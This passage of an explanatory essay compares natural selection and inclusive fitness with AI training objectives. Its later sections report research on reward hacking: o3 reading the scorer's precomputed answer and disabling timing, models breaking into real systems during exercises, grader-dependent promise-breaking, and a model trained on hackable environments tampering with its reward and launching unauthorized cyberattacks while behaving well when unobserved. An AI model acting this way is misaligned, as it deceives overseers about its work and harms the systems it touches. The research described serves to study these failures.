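The rule gets the direction right in every row, but the fitted cost rises from 1.22 to 1.38 even though the nests, predators and sisters stay the same. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), van Veelen argues that getting the direction right is therefore only a weak reason to use the rule. An even cruder rule, which ignores the sister and fits a single number for the gene's net effect, also gets the direction right. He derives a family of rules, one for each way in which fitness can depend on an animal's own behaviour and its partner's. The suitable rule for the sisters keeps the loss of 0.6 as a separate term, as the inequality above does, and all three numbers then stay constant. He thinks biologists should find out how fitness depends on behaviour and choose the rule to match, and that it makes no sense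 to test whether Hamilton's rule holds.

Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, compares the regression version to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes. The breakdown by state is useful for thinking about why someone won, but it cannot predict the result, because it only restates the result in more detail.

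Non-additive effects are a bigger problem for an individual's inclusive fitness than for Hamilton's rule. When both sisters leave their nests, they lose 1.2 offspring between them, but neither would have lost any of these if either had stayed. We could attribute the whole loss to each sister, but then we would count it twice. Grafen, a leading defender of inclusive fitness, wrote in 2006 that how to define it without additivity was unsettled.

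Wild and West split such joint effects equally, though their own model also includes competition between neighbours, which the sisters do not face. With an equal split, each sister's help lowers her own fitness by 1.3 and raises her sister's by 2.7, and half of 2.7 exceeds 1.3 by 0.05. Because the result is positive, we can correctly infer that helpers end up in the majority. But 0.05 is the advantage of helping when exactly half the population help, and we cannot tell from it that the population settles at two thirds helpers.

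### The controversy of 2010

The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita, together with Wilson, attacked the whole inclusive fitness approach in *The evolution of eusociality* (2010). The paper is about species such as ants, in which some members give up reproduction to raise the young of others. According to Harvard Gazette's *The ties that bind* (2010), their modelling showed that ordinary natural selection explains such societies without any theory of kin selection (selection that works through effects on relatives). They also held that inclusive fitness needs "stringent assumptions", such as weak selection, effects that add up, and interactions in pairs. Wilson had once been one of inclusive fitness theory's main proponents, as Woodford (2019) notes in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*.

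The next year, 137 biologists signed a reply, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011). They denied that the theory needs any of these assumptions and called it "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself", because it divides selection into effects on the actor and effects on relatives. They also made a separate claim, that selection leads organisms to become adapted "as if to maximize their inclusive fitness". The division is always possible, as the regression table illustrates, but claim 3 is not equally general.

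Abbot and colleagues' evidence from nature is more persuasive. Inclusive fitness theory predicts how parents should divide their investment between sons and daughters, for example when brothers compete with one another for mates. They report that the theory explains up to 96 percent of the variation in sex ratios across species and up to 66 percent within species. The average for studies in ecology and evolution is 5.4 percent. These results contradict the charge, as they summarize it, that the theory is of "little value". But sex ratios are only one kind of trait, and explaining them does not prove that organisms maximize inclusive fitness in everything they do.

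Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, examined a wider range of models like the one in the 2010 paper and judged all three of that paper's new conclusions "essentially false". They found that relatedness does affect whether sterile workers evolve. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, replied that Liao and colleagues had modelled hypothetical situations with no bearing on real insect societies, and had not used inclusive fitness to analyse their own models.

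The critics made a stronger case in 2013, when Benjamin Allen, Nowak and Wilson described an imaginary "hanger-on" trait. Its carriers seek out successful individuals but do nothing for them. Individuals with a hanger-on for a partner have more offspring, so regression assigns the trait a positive benefit. Birch accepts that fitted costs and benefits can therefore mislead about causes. Allen and his co-authors also concluded that there is no universal quantity that organisms evolve to maximize, and that biologists don't need one.

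### What the maximization proofs assume

Claim 3 needs a proof that connects gene frequencies with the behaviour of individuals. Grafen has worked on one since the late 1990s in a project he calls formal Darwinism. He describes a population in two ways, once with Price's equation for the change in gene frequencies and once as a set of agents who each choose the best available option. He then proves that if every organism already does the best it can, selection is not expected to change any gene's frequency, and no available alternative could spread. He also proves the converse, that if selection is neither changing frequencies nor able to favour an alternative, every organism is doing the best it can.

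These links do not guarantee that a population will ever reach such a state. When Grafen extended them to inclusive fitness in 2006, he assumed that the effects of social behaviour are additive, which he acknowledged is not realistic in general.

Okasha and Johannes Martens found in 2016 that without additivity, claim 3 does not hold in general even if biologists use fitted costs and benefits, although the rule for gene frequencies still does. Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, reply that maximization holds again if organisms perform each behaviour with some probability instead of always doing one or the other.

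In 2020 Laurent Lehmann and François Rousset obtained a more general result. In a population that no mutant can invade, a quantity called inclusive fitness is at a maximum, but this quantity is an average over all carriers of a gene and depends on events in earlier generations, which no living animal controls. Each animal can appear to maximize its own inclusive fitness, given that the others do the same, only when selection is weak.

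### Evolution in small steps

Birch's proposed settlement also relies on weak selection, in the sense that a mutant differs only slightly from everyone else. Suppose that all the sisters help with probability *q*, and a mutant helps slightly more often. Each unit of extra help costs her 1 + 0.6*q* offspring and brings her sister 3 − 0.6*q*, so the change in her inclusive fitness per unit is

0.5 × (3 − 0.6*q*) − (1 + 0.6*q*) = 0.5 − 0.9*q*

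If *q* is 0.3, this comes to 0.23. A mutant who helps one percentage point more often gains 0.0023. The joint effect now arises only from the extra help that both sisters give, and it is about 0.00003. Ignoring it barely changes the result, so we can again say what each sister's behaviour causes.

When mutations are small, the probability of helping rises to 5/9 (about 56 percent), where the expression reaches zero. When the sisters either always helped or never helped, the population settled at two thirds. The same costs and benefits lead to different amounts of help depending on the size of the mutations. Neither result is best for the population, because females would have the most young (5.4 on average) if everyone always helped.

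Hamilton believed that most adaptation happens in small steps, and Birch defends this with an argument from Fisher. If someone turns the focusing knob of a microscope at random, a tiny turn has an even chance of sharpening the image, but a large one will probably overshoot. Later work by H. Allen Orr suggests that the first steps towards an optimum are often larger than Fisher thought. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* points out that chance can eliminate a slightly favourable mutation in some wasps and bees with simple societies, because their effective populations are only about 100.

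Birch thinks that when adaptation is gradual, only inclusive fitness can serve as the standard for whether a small change is an improvement. He imagines a behaviour that evolves in three stages. Selection first increases the benefit to the actor, then increases the help given to relatives, and finally reduces the cost of that help. The actor's own reproduction falls in the second stage, and the relatives' reproduction need not increase in the first or third. But every successful mutation raises the actor's inclusive fitness.

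Birch does not conclude that organisms maximize inclusive fitness. Improvement may stall because the environment changes, chance overrides selection, or genetics prevent it. He treats claim 3 as a conjecture that may be true of some populations some of the time, and that biologists have to test case by case. Levin and Grafen concede the technical difficulties but call inclusive fitness an indispensable approximation for understanding how organisms are built.

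### Which offspring to remove

Biologists still disagree about how to calculate inclusive fitness. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions argued in 2019 that Hamilton's instruction to remove the effects of others leads to absurd results. They considered a species in which only one of two partners can breed, and only with the other's help. Suppose the partners are sisters, one of them chooses the roles, and the pair would raise two young. If she breeds, both young depend on her sister's help, so removing them leaves her with a score of zero. If she helps her sister breed, she is credited with half of the two young, for a score of one. By this calculation, she should help, although breeding would pass on more of her genes.

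They proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an animal's own offspring and adds its effects on relatives. This sum produced the double count earlier. They avoid the error by comparing an animal's score with what it would have been if that animal alone had acted differently. The help the animal receives is the same in both cases and cancels out.

Wild and West reply that Fromhage and Jennions removed too much. They think Hamilton meant to remove only the amount by which the help from an animal's own neighbours differs from the population average. A partner who gives up breeding loses two young and gains half of two, so she does better to breed. Wild and West also show that the corrected folk measure agrees with ordinary inclusive fitness in their worked example, and they see no point in introducing an error and then correcting it.

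Their argument about the breeding pair is convincing, but their formula affects claim 2. It adds the effect of an animal's departure from average behaviour to the population's average number of offspring. These departures cancel across the population, so average inclusive fitness equals the average number of offspring. For the sisters who steal food, average inclusive fitness falls from 4 to 3.5 by this formula, but it rose by Hamilton's original count. Whether selection raises average inclusive fitness can therefore depend on which version of the definition we use.

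### Slope without a formula

Inclusive fitness comes closest to serving as a loss function when evolution proceeds in small steps. For the sisters, the expression 0.5 − 0.9*q* gives the direction in which selection pushes their behaviour, much as the gradient gives the direction in which training pushes a parameter. In this respect, inclusive fitness resembles the gradient more than the loss.

This slope comes from the effect of extra help among neighbours who already help with a certain probability, and it changes when that probability changes. The gradient in training comes instead from a formula chosen beforehand. With only one trait, we can always construct a formula that has the right slope, here 0.5*q* − 0.45*q*², but it is neither any sister's inclusive fitness nor her number of offspring. With several interacting traits, there may be no such formula, as with the two players in the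 previous section who circled forever while each followed its own gradient.

The statement that evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness is therefore defensible only as shorthand. It can mean that small heritable changes tended to spread among our ancestors if they raised inclusive fitness in the conditions of the time. It does not imply that selection was raising a fixed score throughout human evolution, or that our ancestors ever behaved as if they were maximizing one.

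## Whose fitness counts: the gene's, the organism's or the group's?

Inclusive fitness is a score for an organism, but genes are what spread or die out under Hamilton's rule. A gene that spreads usually helps the organism too, as when a gene for better camouflage spreads because it keeps moths alive. But some genes spread while harming the animals that carry them, and some behaviour helps a group while harming the animal that performs it. In such cases, "what evolution selects for" means one thing for the gene, another for the organism and perhaps a third for the group.

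Biologists have argued about this for decades under the heading of the "unit of selection". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd separates four questions that share this name. For the peppered moth, the answers are fairly easy:

- What does selection act on directly? The moth, because a bird spots or overlooks the whole animal. (Lloyd calls this the interactor.)
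- What passes on its structure by copying? The gene for wing colour. (This is the replicator.)
- What has the adaptation? The moth, if dark wings count as one.
- What benefits in the long run? On one influential view, the gene, whose copies outlast every moth.

Dark wings may not count as an adaptation, because the word has two meanings. It can mean any trait that selection has favoured, which includes dark wings, or only a new design that selection has built up over many steps. Dark moths existed before the soot, and selection only made them common, whereas some of Darwin's finches evolved beaks of a shape that none of their ancestors had. A biologist can therefore hold that selection acts on groups without believing that groups have adaptations in the stricter sense. Lloyd thinks both sides in the dispute over group selection often missed this.

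### The case for genes

In the early 1960s the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their breeding so that their group does not run out of food. The standard objection is that a group of restrained breeders has no protection against an animal that breeds freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that such free-riders benefit from the others' restraint without limiting their own breeding. They leave more offspring and their type takes over, a process Richard Dawkins called "subversion from within".

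In 1966 the biologist George Williams proposed that biologists should assume selection between alternative versions of a gene is enough to explain an adaptation, unless the evidence clearly shows otherwise. Williams and Richard Dawkins pointed out that sex breaks up an organism's combination of genes after one generation, while copies of a single gene can last for thousands of generations. Dawkins concluded that genes are the long-term beneficiaries of selection, and he called organisms "vehicles" that house and spread genes.

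This answers the questions about copying and long-term benefit well, but it leaves open what selection acts on. Okasha (2009), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that we can describe selection at many levels from the gene's point of view, so taking that view does not tell us at which level selection is happening. Some philosophers claim that every case of selection also has a causal account in terms of genes. Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, denies that they have such an account independent of other levels. The moth example supports her view, since a gene for dark wings spreads only because of how birds respond to a moth's appearance.

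### Altruists in two groups

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, differential reproduction and heritability) do not mention organisms. He argued in 1970 that genes, cells, groups and species can also meet them, though selection is not equally effective at every level. Okasha points out that animals descend from cells that once lived and reproduced alone. If selection could never favour a group of cells over single cells, it would be hard to explain how bodies evolved.

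The best-known defence of group selection is the 1998 book *Unto Others* by Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson (no relation of E. O. Wilson). Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, reproduces their central example before criticizing it. There are two groups of 100 animals, one with 20 altruists and the other with 80. Every animal would have 10 offspring if nobody helped. Each altruist has 1 fewer offspring as a result of helping, and the other 99 members of its group have 5 more in total, split equally. In the group with 20 altruists, an altruist has 10 − 1 + 5 × 19/99 = 9.96 offspring, and a non-altruist has 10 + 5 × 20/99 = 11.01.

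| | Group with few altruists | Group with many altruists | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists before | 20 percent | 80 percent | 50 percent |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Altruists after | 18.4 percent | 78.7 percent | 51.6 percent |

The share of altruists falls within each group but rises overall from 50 to 51.6 percent, because the group where most of them live produces more offspring.

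The result depends on the groups having different proportions of altruists. If both groups were half altruists, the altruists' share would fall to 47.8 percent. The groups also have to mix from time to time and form again with different proportions. If they stayed apart, the altruists' share would keep falling in each group until none were left.

Hamilton's rule also predicts that altruism will spread here, because altruists are grouped with other altruists more often than non-altruists are. West and other kin-selection theorists go further and hold that kin selection can explain every model and real case of group selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists who study selection at several levels reply that the two kinds of model are not equivalent, partly because kin-selection models tend to leave out interactions between genes.

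Gildenhuys accepts Sober and Wilson's arithmetic but denies that it describes selection between groups. Every fitness value in the calculation belongs to a type of animal. The groups do not produce new groups, because they dissolve into one population from which the next groups form. On his account, altruism is a trait of individual animals, and whether it increases their fitness depends on the animals around them.

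Lloyd's questions may have different answers for these groups. Gildenhuys gives good reasons to deny that the groups reproduce, and they are unlikely to have adaptations of their own. But selection may act on them, because an altruist has three more offspring in one group than in the other.

### Two ways to divide the same change

Sober and Wilson see two opposed processes in their example, with selection between groups favouring altruism and selection within groups favouring selfishness. A version of Price's equation from 1972 puts numbers on this:

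change in overall share = covariance of (group output, group's share) + average of (group output × change in group's share)

A group's output is its number of offspring divided by the average for all groups, or 0.9 for the first group and 1.1 for the second. The covariance measures whether groups with more altruists have a higher output. It is the average of (0.9 − 1) × (0.2 − 0.5) and (1.1 − 1) × (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.03. The altruists' share falls by 1.56 percentage points within the first group and 1.27 within the second. Multiplying each loss by its group's output and averaging the results gives 1.4 points. So selection between groups raises the altruists' overall share by 3 points, selection within groups lowers it by 1.4, and the net gain is 1.6.

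Many biologists who do field and breeding experiments prefer a different method, contextual analysis. It uses regression to separate the effect of an animal's own behaviour from the effect of its group's make-up. For Sober and Wilson's animals, the result is

offspring = 10 + 5.05 × (group's share of altruists) − 1.05 × (1 for an altruist, 0 for a non-altruist)

The numbers differ slightly from 5 and 1 because an altruist counts towards its group's share but does not help itself. To find each effect's contribution, we multiply 5.05 by the variance in the groups' shares (0.09) and −1.05 by the variance among individuals (0.25), then divide both results by the average of 12 offspring. The group effect is +3.8 points and the individual effect is −2.2.

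The total is 1.6 again, but the parts differ. Price's equation compares the groups' total output, which in the altruistic group is lower than it would be if altruism did not reduce its many altruists' own reproduction. Contextual analysis counts that entire reduction as an individual effect.

The difference matters more if a moth's neighbors have no effect on how many offspring it leaves. Suppose dark moths leave four offspring and light moths three wherever they live, and that one wood has 20 dark moths out of 100 and another has 80. The overall share of dark moths rises from 50 to 57.1 percent. Price's equation attributes 2.6 of these 7.1 points to selection between woods, just because the wood with more dark moths produces more young. Contextual analysis attributes none of them to the woods, which seems right. But it can mislead too. If each wood had room for the same number of young,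 neither would produce more than the other, yet contextual analysis would still find a group effect, because any moth does worse among strong competitors.

Lloyd also complains that Price's equation makes it easy to confuse inheritance with selection. When biologists apply the equation to a single population of organisms, its last term measures how offspring differ from their parents. When they apply it to groups, the same term measures selection inside the groups.

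Neither method works without data on who lived with whom. The myxoma virus gradually became less deadly after people released it in Australia to kill rabbits. Some biologists credited selection between groups of viruses, with each infected rabbit holding one group, and others credited selection between individual viruses. Both kinds of model predicted a milder virus, and nobody knew whether the groups were mixed or uniform. In 1988 Lloyd blamed Williams's rule of method for such gaps, arguing that biologists who assume the simplest explanation is enough may never collect the data that could refute it. Williams, who had been the leading critic of group selection, wrote in a 1990 review that her analysis of the case made more sense than any other he had seen. Experiments on flour beetles and hens have shown that selection between groups can be effective when people impose it.

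### A chromosome that harms its mouse

Genes can also spread in ways that harm the organism that carries them. This happens in Okasha's fruit flies, whose X chromosome destroys sperm with a Y. It also happens in house mice, where biologists have measured the harm. Some house mice carry the *t*-haplotype, a set of linked genes that takes up about a third of chromosome 17. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. But the *t*-haplotype makes products that impair how his sperm swim, along with a partial antidote that stays inside the sperm that carry it.

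A parent with one copy of a gene normally has an even chance of passing it to each offspring. In *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013) tested this with descendants of wild Swiss mice. When only the father carried the *t*-haplotype, 89.7 percent of 175 pups inherited it. When only the mother carried it, 51.8 percent of 203 pups did.

Embryos that inherit two copies of the *t*-haplotype die before birth. If both parents are carriers, about 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 percent of embryos should die this way. Lindholm and colleagues found that the litters of such pairs were about 40 percent smaller, with roughly four pups instead of seven. *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice* notes that male carriers also father very few young when their sperm compete with a normal male's, probably because the antidote does not fully protect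 the sperm that carry the *t*-haplotype.

The bias in sperm makes the *t*-haplotype more common, and the deaths of embryos make it rarer. The share of carriers in a population ranges from zero to about 30 percent (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026, *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*). A male with one copy passes on the *t*-haplotype nine times as often as its normal counterpart, so it is successful by that measure, but mice do better without it if success means the number of surviving pups. The *t*-haplotype has existed for more than a million years, and selection has not removed it.

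### Genes as traits and genes as molecules

The word "gene" has two senses here. A Mendelian gene is whatever parents pass on that makes their offspring differ in some trait, such as flower colour. Gregor Mendel worked out the rules of inheritance from pea plants in the 1860s without knowing about DNA. A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA. People sometimes mix up the two senses when they summarize the gene's-eye view by saying that evolution favours whatever makes the most copies of a piece of DNA.

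Natural selection depends on heritable differences, so it works on genes in Mendel's sense, and the number of DNA molecules doesn't matter in itself. A tumour may make billions of copies of a patient's DNA, but the patient's children inherit none of them. An animal that kept ten spare copies of its genome in every cell would have far more DNA but no more offspring. Human red blood cells discard their DNA as they mature.

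Transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can insert extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, complicate this. Presgraves and colleagues note that they make up the largest single part of many genomes and that most of them are parasites, which do nothing useful for the organism. They can succeed anyway, but they still have to get into the next generation, and a new copy in a skin cell dies with the animal.

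### Counting individuals, biomass or species

Evolution's most successful products also suggest no single target, because which ones are most successful depends on what we count. *Pelagibacter*, a tiny ocean bacterium with very few genes, may have the most individuals, with an estimated 10²⁸ cells. Plants have the most biomass, mostly because of trees. Beetles have more named species than any other order of animals. Humans control the most energy of any species, including what they burn in engines and power stations. Depending on the measure, someone might conclude that evolution aims at small size, large size, variety or industry.

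Biologists can reply that fitness is meant to compare variants within a population, not to rank species, and that what helps a variant may harm the species. An unborn sand tiger shark that eats its siblings in the womb can raise its own fitness while reducing the number of sharks. This is a good reply, but it also rules out some popular evidence about humans. People cite our population of over eight billion to show that we are a success for evolution, or falling birth rates to show that we are a failure. Neither figure shows whether people with one heritable trait leave more descendants than people with another.

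In AI training, the loss scores the output of the whole network, and each parameter changes according to its effect on that score. A parameter therefore cannot spread while harming the network, as the *t*-haplotype spreads while harming the mouse. Developers sometimes add a second term to the loss, such as a penalty for large parameters, but then they must also specify how much it counts. Competition between AI firms may affect which networks stay in use, but it does not change what the loss scores during a training run.

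## How much of what developers want is written in the loss function?

Developers choose what a training run scores. One critic of the argument from evolution claims that they have complete control over what they reward, like breeders who can select for any trait they please. This is true for the one-parameter model from the first section, where somebody chose the answer 6 and *w* went to 3. But developers want a language model to give true and useful answers, and nobody has a formula for whether an answer is true or useful.

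Developers get around this by training in stages. In each stage, a program can calculate the score exactly, but what the score favours depends on material from elsewhere.

| Stage | What the program scores | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | The probability the model gave to the actual next word | Collected text |
| Learning from preferences | A reward model's rating of the answer | People's choices between answers |
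| Checkable tasks | Whether the answer passes a test | The authors of the questions and tests |
| Written principles | How well the answer fits a document | The document, and whoever applies it |

### Predicting text

In the first stage, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −average of ln P(actual next token)

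If the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.25, the loss for that token is 1.39. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero.

This formula is definite, but it has no term for truth. Suppose that 70 percent of the sentences about whether astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China claim that they can, and 30 percent correctly deny it. If nothing else in the text indicates which claim is coming, a model achieves the lowest average loss, 0.61, by assigning the myth a probability of 70 percent. A model that assigns the truth a probability of 99 percent has an average loss of 3.23, so gradient descent moves it towards the myth.

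Developers can change this by changing the text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, one of the company's language models, lists material from the public internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as training data. Anthropic removed duplicates and used classifiers to filter the data. The company expresses much of what it wants from this stage through these choices rather than in the loss function.

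### Learning from preferences

A model that predicts text well can continue a rude argument as readily as it answers a question. To make it more helpful, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that developers turn these preferences into a reward model, then train the language model to produce answers that people prefer. (A reward is a loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better.) Developers learn the reward from preferences because it is hard to specify exactly which behaviour is desirable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* presents learning an approximate reward as one way around this problem, but warns that optimizing the approximation can be dangerous.

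The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one 60 to 40. The formula fits this if the flattering answer scores higher by ln(60 ÷ 40) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Developers then train the language model to maximize

average reward − β × KL

KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the answers the model now gives, of ln(new probability ÷ old probability). The penalty discourages strange answers that the reward model overrates, and β sets the penalty's weight.

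The best a model can do on this objective has a simple form:

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ β)

If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to flatter half the time, at odds of 1 to 1, now has odds of 58 to 1 and flatters about 98 percent of the time.

No rater asked for this. With a β of 1, the same raters and the same reward model would have produced a model that flatters 60 percent of the time. Both numbers follow exactly from the objective, yet the developers may have picked β without thinking about flattery at all. Nor does the reward gap reveal why raters chose as they did. The flattering answers may have been clearer, or 60 percent of the raters may like flattery while the other 40 percent detest it. (In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it was too flattering.)

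The reward model is also less explicit than the squared error in the first section. A program can calculate its score for any answer, but the score comes from a large neural network, and nobody can read the network's parameters and list the answers it would overrate.

### Checkable tasks

In mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, developers can often do without raters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason from rewards for accuracy and format alone. The guide says its developers did not score the individual steps of its reasoning, partly because a model can learn to write steps that look correct to the scorer but aren't.

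Rewarding only correct answers avoids this particular problem, but training can still change things that the reward leaves out. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and the program calculates for each answer

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ spread of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the only correct answer out of five has four times the advantage that each correct answer has when four of the five are correct.

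*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that training with such a reward also pushed a model towards its "THINK" mode of answering. The reward depended only on the final answer, so no one had specified this change, though it may well be harmless. To find a cause, the paper examines 20 answers to each of 256 training questions. Groups with few correct answers tended to belong to harder questions, and the correct answers to those questions were more THINK-like. The largest advantages therefore tended to go to THINK-like answers.

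### Written principles

Anthropic also tries to write down what it wants in ordinary language. According to the Opus 5 card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, the later training stages are meant to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in "Claude's constitution", which the company publishes. Such a document can cover far more of what developers want than a test of whether code runs.

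Gradient descent cannot use written principles directly, however, so somebody has to turn them into examples for the model to imitate or into scores. In one method, which Anthropic described in 2022, a model reads two answers and chooses the one that better fits a given principle. Developers can then train a reward model on these choices, just as they do with people's choices.

Suppose the principle is to be honest but kind, and a user asks about a dull poem. The judge has to decide whether praising the rhythm is kindness or flattery. If it chooses the flattering answer 60 percent of the time, training with the same β again produces a model that flatters 98 percent of the time. The flattery comes from the judge's reading of the principle, which is what the loss contains. Anthropic also still uses human judges, since both cards mention crowd workers who select preferred answers.

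### High scores that nobody wanted

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way developers did not want. Evidence from the past two years suggests that it is hard to avoid even with care, because developers do not have complete control over what they reward.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, describes tests of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, which a scorer would time and compare with a correct solution. The program o3 wrote searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already worked out, returned that answer, and disabled the step needed to time it properly.

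METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually did it in every run of one of those tasks. METR suspects the rate was higher because o3 could read the entire scoring function in RE-Bench, though those tasks may also be harder.

Ignorance of what users want does not explain all of this. After o3 produced its plan for the timing task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When the instructions presented that task as help for scientists, with real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR admits the scenario was somewhat contrived and o3 may have recognized this. Human testers could have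 earned money by cheating, but METR knows of only one who used a similar trick.

METR's tests were not part of o3's training, so o3 gained no reward by cheating on them. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that similar tricks earned reward during training. METR did not observe that training, but the inference is plausible because, if training rewards code for passing tests, code that fools the tests earns the same reward as code that solves the problem.

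The problem continued after o3. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure reliable, but the gap gives some idea of how much can depend on whether one goes by the score or by what the testers intended.

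Developers can also lose track of what their models have learned from rewards. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic searched its models and training data for the source of this biased reasoning. It found examples in training transcripts, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause even with access to every reward it had used. Anthropic adds that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

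Developers have complete control over the formula, but much less over what it ends up favouring. They can reward anything they can get a program, a rater or another model to recognize. If they want honesty, they can only reward answers that one of these judges considers honest, rather than honesty itself.

### Does a model come to want its reward?

A mismatch between the formula and what developers intended does not determine what goal, if any, the model learns. For example, the agent in the first section earned a point for reaching a door in mazes where every door was red.

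In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target. He was objecting to the assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning must, by definition, try to get as much reward as possible. The training program uses the point in the maze to strengthen whatever in the network led the agent to the door, not to give the agent something to enjoy or collect. This might be a tendency to detect doors and move towards them, or a tendency to move towards red things. A thought about reward would become stronger only if the agent had one and it contributed to the success.

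Training favours agents that get reward, whether or not they want it. In the maze, it favours agents that want doors or red things as much as agents that want reward, because doors and red things always come with the reward. Turner's counterexample was humans and inclusive fitness, so here the argument from evolution counts against one fear about AI, that trained systems will care above all about their own reward signal. But the developers did not intend to build a robot that wants red things either, so this may not reassure them much.

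Critics reply that a training method that merely strengthens what worked could still produce a network that plans how to get reward, much like the mesa-optimizers described by Hubinger and colleagues. A second objection is that language models are trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and AI training before developers start rewarding them. Thoughts about the grader can therefore occur early, lead to reward and be strengthened. Turner has since accepted the second objection and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

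It is hard to tell whether a model does this, because a model that acts to please its grader and one that acts to help its user behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They wrote thousands of fictitious articles, memos and transcripts. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise.

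| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent |

The documents had to describe the grader and another party as wanting different things, because in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, and the results were useless. To check the final method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

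The versions of o3 in the table come from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, so the percentages do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. But the large shift between the early and late versions is hard to reconcile with the view that reward only strengthens habits. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The experiment cannot show that the model valued approval for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how far behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, whatever the reason.

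Released models show milder signs of this. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, with only modest effects on its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues recount that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

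Reward hacking seems to encourage this. Højmark and colleagues also compared an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that other researchers had trained to hack. Swapping the beliefs about the grader changed the original's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the hacking version's by 86. They cite a November 2025 study by a group at Anthropic in which training on open reward hacking led to more misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training. One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the trick is allowed, which narrows the gap between reward and intention by changing the request instead of the reward.

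In a larger experiment, described in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be hackable, to see what might have happened if Anthropic had not worked to prevent reward hacking. The model learned to hack, and in simulated tests it also took seriously harmful actions to satisfy a grader, including tampering with its own reward function. The trained model launched unauthorized cyberattacks, which the version from before this training never did. It appeared well-behaved when there was no clear grader or no reward to gain by misbehaving.

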